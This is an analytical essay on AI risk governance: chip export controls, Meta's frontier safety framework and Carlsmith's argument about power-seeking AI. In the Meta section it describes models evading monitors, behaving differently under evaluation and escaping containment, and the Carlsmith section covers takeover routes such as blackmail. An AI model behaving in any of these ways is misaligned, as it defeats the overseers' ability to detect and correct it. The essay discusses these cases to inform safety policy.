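US export controls on China are the main test so far of whether a government can restrict compute. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The rules also covered items for chipmaking and supercomputers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In December 2024 BIS tightened the controls to stop China from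 making advanced chips itself, and added 140 organizations to a trade blacklist, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The Biden administration also tried to control finished models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This control makes sense if the danger comes from how people use a model, because anyone who gets the weights can skip the training. But the rule left out open-weight models, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

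Despite these controls, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that they have built competitive models at much lower cost. They had several ways to make up for the chips they couldn't import.

One way was to rent chips abroad. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The results of the chips' computations were available in China even though the chips never entered the country.

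Another was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets a follower benefit from the compute that another company used to train the stronger model. It is less useful to a developer trying to take the lead, who has no stronger model to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent it, apparently with some success. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date, and a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

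Developers can also get more from the compute they have. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. A smaller model generally takes less compute to run, and less to train on the same amount of text.

### The rule on rented computing

A BIS rule aimed at rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls.

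Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the covered chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license because they might be diverted, though qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule also formally abolished the unused control on model weights.

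"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is low enough to cover large training runs, which often use thousands of chips.

The threshold applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work over a network. So a Chinese company could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers without triggering the requirement. One large training run would be hard to split this way, but copies of a finished model would be easy to spread across data centers because they don't need to communicate. The rule is therefore better suited to limiting training than to limiting use.

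It seems to have worried the companies it targets. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually goes about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* stresses that the U.S. government and American AI companies are acting at the same time against methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

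If Moonshot's releases came half as often but each was as large an advance as before, the company would progress at half its earlier speed. A developer that starts six months behind and moves at half the leader's speed is twelve months behind after one year and eighteen after two. However, a company that waits longer between releases may make a bigger advance each time. Moonshot's figure is also only a forecast, made by unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. The company might still get licenses or find other suppliers.

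### How far better methods can replace compute

The length of any delay depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, and estimates of that rate differ a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

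In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the period, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

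Suppose export controls leave a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs for some capability, and its supply never grows. The developer then has to wait until better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI, reading "several" as three | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, faster possibility | 10 times | 1 year |
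| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

The fast estimates are the most relevant to a developer that is catching up, but they may include gains from distillation as well as from better methods. If so, they overstate how quickly a developer could catch up without access to a stronger model to learn from.

Patel and Han's estimate may be too low because their models were small. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites experiments in which new algorithms saved more compute at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A developer without enough chips for the large run would miss most of the benefit, so better methods would be a poor substitute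 for compute. Davidson thinks the effect is much smaller when the comparison covers only a year or so of growth. In another invented example, new methods improve efficiency by a factor of about 3 when a company also triples its compute, and by a factor of 2.5 when it doesn't.

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seemed to show much faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The usual measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times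 as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a drop of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17 percent more probability on average. A later METR update gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

It would be a mistake to conclude that methods started replacing compute seven times as fast. Loss depends on something like this product:

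effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods and data

A hundredfold rise in effective compute could come from a hundred times as much physical compute, or from ten times as much and a tenfold gain in efficiency. Plotting loss against each model's date, as Cotra and Denain did, can't distinguish these two cases.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation for OpenAI's improvement that involves a lot of ordinary compute. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with unused computing capacity to draw on. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on. If it is right, a developer with few chips could not expect a similar improvement.

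The measurement may also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, but doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artifact.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this applies to Anthropic's models, among others. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining loss, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from 19 open-weight models that scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points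 a year at the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open models. A limit on pretraining alone might therefore leave about half of the progress untouched. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, so we can't infer from Ivanov's result how fast a developer with few chips could improve its models.

AI may become another substitute for compute by doing more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labor has already made progress about twice as fast without causing a compute shortage. That counts against the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more chips. But human and AI researchers still need compute to run experiments, and Davidson thinks it could become the bottleneck later.

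### What the delay is worth

The export controls have delayed Chinese developers, and the delay is probably longer now that BIS and the American AI companies are working together to close off substitutes. But the controls have not removed the condition, because Chinese developers still have compute and need less of it each year to reach a given capability. The controls also leave American developers free to train the world's most capable models, so even complete success against China would not close any pathway that starts with an American model.

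The best argument for the delay concerns open models. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. If the next generation arrives six months later, defenders have six more months to patch flaws before attackers can use it. A longer lead might also let American companies slow down for safety reasons with less worry that a Chinese competitor will overtake them.

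Sceptics can answer that American companies may use their lead over China to go faster rather than slow down. Export controls do nothing to make them slow down, and they compete with each other however far behind China is. The controls also give Chinese developers a strong reason to find more efficient methods and make their own chips, much as the disruption of drug ingredients gave methamphetamine producers a reason to change their process. Efficient methods spread easily once published. If China learns to make enough advanced chips, the United States will lose most of its ability to restrict compute there, including under any later agreement to limit the most dangerous training runs.

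The delay therefore helps more against misuse than against loss of control. Defenders can use six months to patch software whether or not anyone cooperates, but a delay in China, however long, reduces the danger from an American system only if its developer uses the time to make it safer.

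## Meta's test of whether an AI model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe

Governments can limit who buys chips, but each AI company decides whether to release its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' published policies on managing catastrophic risks. Most such policies set their thresholds by what a model can do, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum. Meta instead started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and asked whether its model would be a necessary condition for them.

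### The 2025 and 2026 versions

Meta (2025) published its first policy, *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. It lists catastrophic outcomes and, for each, one or more threat scenarios, meaning events that might be enough to cause it. In one scenario, a small group with little skill becomes able to do complex chemical and biological work. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the model is necessary, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

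Meta published the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. Meta kept "uniquely enable" for part of the top tier but deleted the sentence about "this particular model". "Uniquely enable" now means only being "an essential controlling factor".

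| Tier | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
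| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |

The 2026 thresholds are easier to reach than the 2025 ones, but the consequences of reaching them sound milder. In practice, the consequences differ less than their labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let Meta resume development once it had found adequate mitigations.

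Meta has already applied the new wording. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says that tests of a model without its safeguards could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

A lot therefore depends on how good the safeguards have to be. Meta's illustrative minimum standard for one biology test is safe responses to at least 80 percent of dangerous requests, and to at least 40 percent when people use typical tricks to get around refusals. If a safeguard stops 40 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 1 percent chance of stopping five in a row. Meta says it may set a higher standard for riskier models or deployments.

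### Which risks count

Meta includes a risk only if it meets four criteria. The outcome must be plausible, meaning that Meta can identify a causal pathway and simulate part of it. It must be catastrophic, with devastating harm on a large scale. It must also be "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens. The last criterion seems to exclude gradual harms such as Chin's scenario of AI displacing human labor, and Meta says it handles such harms through other processes.

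In the 2025 version, an outcome was net new if the actor described could not currently achieve it with existing tools and resources at the scale and cost described. Existing tools would presumably include other companies' models. So if a rival released a model that let a small group make a weapon, that outcome would no longer be net new, and Meta could drop it from the framework even though it had just become possible.

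The 2026 version fixes this by using what people could achieve "without access to general-purpose AI" as the baseline, so a rival's release no longer affects the result. Meta made a similar change to its cyberattack scenarios, which now compare an attack's cost with what would be feasible without advanced AI rather than with black-market prices.

Meta did not make this change everywhere. In both versions, the control group in an uplift study may use "existing AI models". A study with that control group would find little or no uplift from a model that only matched existing ones, even if all of them were dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline without AI models "pre-AI" and one with existing models "post-AI", and finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

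The reference to cost causes a different problem. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without a model and $900,000 with it. The model is necessary only for carrying out the attack at the lower price. If the scenario specifies that price, even this modest saving could put the model in the critical tier.

### When two models could each enable an attack

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that could help with the same attack, and that having either model is as useful to attackers as having both.

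| Models available to attackers | Yearly chance of the attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| A's only | 10% |
| B's only | 10% |
| Both | 10% |

If either company withholds its model while the other's is available, the risk stays at 10 percent. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so both companies pass the test, even though the two models together have made the attack ten times as likely. This is a case of overdetermination, like Mackie's cricket match.

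If A's model is ready a year before B's, it is unique when A tests it, and the 2025 test would flag it. The test fails if both models are ready at the same time, or if A uses a weaker test and releases its model anyway. B can then release its model too, as can every company after it.

Meta reasoned in 2025 that if its model did not uniquely enable an essential part of a pathway, that part was "still a barrier". This follows if no model can help attackers past that part, but if a rival's model can, that part is no longer a barrier. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) raised this problem within days of Meta's publication, asking whether a model still counts as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

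The smallest blocking set in this example contains both models, so neither company can close the pathway alone. With a pre-AI baseline, Meta's test would at least identify both models, because either one alone raises the risk from 1 to 10 percent. Testing whether a model "substantially contributes" would also identify both if Meta uses that baseline.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem that some courts have dealt with. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that their own precautions would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

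### The case for comparing a model with its rivals

It is reasonable to ask what difference one model makes. If equally useful help is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, withholding a model inconveniences legitimate users and stops few attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities already available elsewhere, and the Beam and Code World Model reports used the same argument to justify releasing those models. In the example, A can't reduce the risk by itself once B has released its model.

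But this depends on attackers being able to switch freely. According to Williams and colleagues, attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 70 could use A's model, 70 could use B's, and 50 could use either. The first release then helps 70 attackers and the second helps another 20, even if the models are equally capable.

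The argument is even weaker for accidents. The essay *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and points out that a second careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The second laboratory also adds risk, since either one could have a leak. With two such laboratories operating independently, the monthly risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Loss of control is more like this than like misuse, because each model could escape control by itself.

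Comparisons with rivals can also let the total risk grow. If every company accepts a 5 percent increase over the riskiest model already available, the risk roughly doubles after 15 releases. European transport regulators also use a relative standard, but they allow no increase in risk over the existing state of the art, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. If companies count models they merely expect from competitors, the standard can weaken before anyone releases a dangerous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

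Other developers have tried to limit how they use the comparison. Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which sets thresholds by capability. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but they could still fall close to the level of the least careful company.

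Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". By May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, because the added risk would be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyzes the first of this year's revisions. It reports that if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report supporting the decision.

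### Loss of control and shared points of failure

When Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, it took a different approach. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems. It does not try to list the harms that could follow, many of which may be impossible to foresee.

Meta then looks for control mechanisms whose failure many pathways share. This is a search for necessary conditions, as is a separate account that names three factors behind loss of control. Meta currently concentrates on two mechanisms:

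- *Evaluation before deployment.* This could fail if AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than a company can test for them, or if a model behaves differently in tests than in use.
- *Monitoring during operation.* This could fail if a model disables its monitors, or adapts its behavior to avoid detection.

To test for the second failure, Meta first checks whether a model can complete a hidden side task without doing much worse on its main task. If it can, Meta gives it a harder test in which it must also avoid detection by a monitoring system. Meta also measures propensity, which is how inclined a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can.

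The protection that evaluation and monitoring offer depends on where they appear in the fault tree. If every pathway requires both to fail, keeping either one working prevents loss of control. If every pathway requires at least one to fail, but some require only evaluation to fail and others only monitoring, prevention requires keeping both working. If any pathway requires neither to fail, the two together are not a blocking set. Meta claims only that "many" pathways involve the failure of one or more mechanisms from a shared set, which includes others besides these two.

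The two mechanisms may also fail together for the same reason, which is called a common cause failure. A model that can tell when someone is evaluating it can probably often tell when someone is monitoring it, and could adjust its behavior in both cases.

One realistic pathway in which people lose control while both mechanisms keep working would show that the pathways do not all converge there. Meta's own list of emerging risks includes a possible example, in which an organization relies on AI until its staff no longer have the skills to review or override the system's decisions. Even if evaluators had described the system accurately before deployment and monitors recorded everything it did, nobody would be able to step in when it malfunctioned.

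Containment is another mechanism on that list. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported in April that the company's model Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed to pose loss-of-control risks. In August, a Meta model got onto the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation because of a mistake in the test setup, and reportedly exploited a flaw in another company's real service. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists the incident under a later version of Muse Spark. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, and better monitoring might have stopped it, but it shows that containment can fail during evaluation, before a company has decided whether to deploy the model.

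A company could also learn from its evaluations that a model is dangerous and deploy it anyway, perhaps to keep up with a competitor. Evaluation and monitoring help only if somebody acts on the results. After the release of an open-weight model, there may be no monitoring results to act on, because Meta can't monitor the copies that other people run, and nothing forces those people to monitor them.

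## Carlsmith's six premises for catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Meta's search for shared control mechanisms covers loss of control in general. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined one version, in which AI systems take power from people. He traced it from start to finish and gave each step a probability.

Carlsmith's argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands how the world works may therefore try to acquire money, computers or influence, even if nobody gave it those aims. Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

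| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
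| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith rounded the product of the premises' probabilities to 5 percent, but he considered this figure tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

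### Which premises someone could make false

Whether APS systems are possible depends mostly on scientific facts that nobody can change. Governments could try to make them unaffordable by restricting chips, but export controls have so far only delayed developers. It may also be getting late to block premise 1. An AI agent has already broken into a healthcare organization after its user did little more than name the target, so Carlsmith's estimate of 65 percent for premise 1 by 2070 now looks low.

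As premise 2 uses the term, manufacturers have an "incentive" to make flammable tables if people want tables and flammable ones are the cheapest to make, even if customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Similarly, customers may want work that only APS systems do well, which would give developers an incentive to build them. Governments could weaken this incentive through taxes or liability, and engineers could weaken it by offering an equally good substitute. Carlsmith's doubts about this premise mostly concern such substitutes, since collections of specialized systems might do most valuable work without amounting to an APS system.

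Premise 3 compares two difficulties, so people can work on either one. Researchers could make safe systems easier to build by controlling a system's objectives better or by limiting its abilities and the situations it encounters. Testers and regulators could make unsafe systems less attractive by finding their faults before release or making developers pay for the harm. Carlsmith thought that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system that hid its tendencies would get around this, but an unsafe system could also be released without deceiving anyone. A developer might knowingly release a system it doubts is safe because the system is profitable or because a rival is about to release one.

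Premise 4 is an OR gate with an input for every deployed system, because it requires only that "some" of them seek power. Suppose developers deploy 20 systems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of seeking power on this scale. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. If one developer makes its system perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 62 percent. To make the premise false, developers would have to prevent all 20 systems from seeking power on this scale.

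Each system also has many ways to seek power. Carlsmith mentions paying or blackmailing people, influencing politics, developing new technology and threatening destruction, as well as peaceful means such as selling useful services. A system trained never to harm anyone directly could still seek power by peaceful means.

Defenders may do better to look for what every such attempt needs. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for a rational attempt at takeover into agency, motivation and incentives. The system must be able to plan, it must have goals that a takeover would serve, and trying must look worthwhile, which requires a realistic chance of success. Good security could remove the incentive without changing the system's goals. But it would have to stay in place around every capable system, including those that careless developers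 run.

Premise 5 applies only if AI has already done at least $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies might then recall products, and governments might agree on bans that had seemed impossible. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Correction could still fail if AI abilities grew too fast, if safe systems cost more than risky ones, or if systems behaved well until they had a good opportunity to take power.

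Denying an AI one of its advantages might not be enough, either. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several, including speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one alone could let artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly outperform humans in science and engineering.

Premise 6 is mostly a value judgment. Barrett and Baum assumed the opposite in their fault tree, where losing control was not in itself a catastrophe. AI systems that took power might create a good future, but it would be unwise to plan on this, because developers would need to have given the systems decent values despite failing to stop them from taking power.

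### Useful for forecasting, but not always for prevention

Halving any of the six probabilities halves the product, so the arithmetic doesn't show which premise to work on. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, the possibility that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070 accounted for 35 of the roughly 95 percentage points against such a catastrophe by then, the largest share of any premise. That estimate matters a great deal to a forecaster, but it was mostly a guess about how hard the science would be. Alignment research could change the probability of premise 3, though Carlsmith found that probability much harder to estimate.

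Not all of the premises are necessary for every pathway. Carlsmith calls the estimate a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that was unattractive to deploy. A system that lacked one of the three APS properties might also seek power. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for such routes. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people or does harm without seeking power.

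As Carlsmith later remarked, premises 4, 5 and 6 are part of almost any story about a power-seeking catastrophe. But they are necessary largely because they describe the catastrophe as it unfolds. Advising a government to make premise 5 false amounts to advising it to stop AI from disempowering humanity, which is correct but doesn't identify a point at which to intervene. Premises 2 and 3 offer more ways to intervene, but they are also the premises a catastrophe could most easily occur without.

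### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that breaking an event into many stages tends to make it look too unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given each a 50 percent chance. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74 percent, and he won it.

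According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way can make three mistakes. They don't change their later estimates enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so each additional stage lowers the overall probability.

The first mistake can matter a lot when the stages share a hidden common cause. Suppose there are six stages and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each stage has a 90 percent chance of happening in a careless world and a 10 percent chance in a careful one, so its average chance is 50 percent. Multiplying 50 percent by itself six times gives 1.6 percent, but the correct probability that all six stages happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27 percent. Once the first stage has happened, we are probably in the careless world, so the second stage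 has an 82 percent chance, and each later stage has about a 90 percent chance if all the earlier ones have happened.

Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning goes too far. The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are, and one surprising election is little evidence of how often forecasters get them wrong. One commenter on the post, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, reported that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another pointed out that the name "fallacy" confuses listing stages with estimating their probabilities badly.

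Carlsmith knew of the objection and tried a version with only three premises: APS systems are feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build (35 percent), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity (20 percent). The product was again about 5 percent. Carlsmith recognized that this match is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

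Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but considered its estimate of 5 percent much too low. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 percent, so six steps give about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares put the three-premise version at 77 percent. He gave the six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that he, too, had not fully escaped the fallacy.

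Soares also argued that Carlsmith should have treated survival, not catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are competent. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers. Moderate-looking guesses can therefore give a risk of 5 percent or 77.5 percent, depending on which outcome is assumed to require all the conditions.

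Carlsmith replied that some events do require several things to happen together, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. He said the task is to work out how many separate conditions an argument depends on, and to make any hidden common cause its own premise. He doubted that Soares's three conditions were all necessary, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also doubted that routes outside the six premises accounted for more than half of the risk.

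They disagreed most concretely about premises 4 and 5. Soares thinks few systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people may never get a warning. He also expects them to waste any warning they get, since the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling, and was already considering a higher probability for premise 5. But he thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme worldwide response, and pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents.

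*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) developed the argument into a long list of things that must go right. A workable plan for using AGI safely has to exist, and a leading organization has to adopt it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organization's managers have to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology. Failure at any of these points could mean ruin. Leaving misuse aside, Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent.

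If Soares is right, removing one cause of ruin leaves all the others, so no single removal would be enough to prevent it. But his list has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in Silver's. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the next, so multiplying the chances of success as if they were independent makes survival look too unlikely. Soares concedes this, and also that an excellent technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's general competence, which affects all of these chances, is low.

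A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, noticed a missing premise. Soares's list matters only if an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and he doesn't state or defend that claim in the post. Carlsmith gave the nearest equivalent, his premise 5, a probability of only 40 percent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite of the error Yudkowsky describes, in which listing many routes to an outcome makes it look too likely. Ten routes with a 10 percent chance each give a total of 65 percent if they are independent, but only 10 percent if they all depend on the same event.

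### One project and many projects

Both sides can be partly right, because the risk from one AI project may be conjunctive while the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one project leads to catastrophe only if its system has reasons to seek power (40 percent), its developers fail to align it with their intentions (30 percent), the system gets access to enough resources (70 percent), and it is strong enough to win (60 percent). If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, their product is about 5 percent.

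| Ten projects in a row | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are independent, with a 5% risk each | 40% |
| Each project has half the risk of the one before | 10% |
| The same safety method works for all or fails for all | 5% |

In this example, each project has four removable conditions if its developer can act on all four. Closing every pathway requires blocking at least one condition in each project, so the smallest blocking sets have ten members. There are 4¹⁰ such sets, or about a million. One company might align its system while another confines a system it couldn't align. But if one developer blocks nothing, its pathway stays open even if every other developer succeeds.

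A measure that covers all ten projects, such as control over a chip supply they all need, would be simpler but could create a new danger. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that restricting frontier models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some risks while increasing the risk of concentrated power.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask what could bring it about. They argue that AI destroys humanity if it becomes extremely powerful and if extremely powerful AI would do so. Humanity therefore survives if either claim is false, and they describe two main ways for each to be false:

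- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight.* People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Any layer that holds is enough to prevent catastrophe, so each is a blocking set by itself. To estimate the risk, they multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on, using the estimates of several imaginary people as examples.

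| Chance that a layer holds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| *Humanity does not survive* | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

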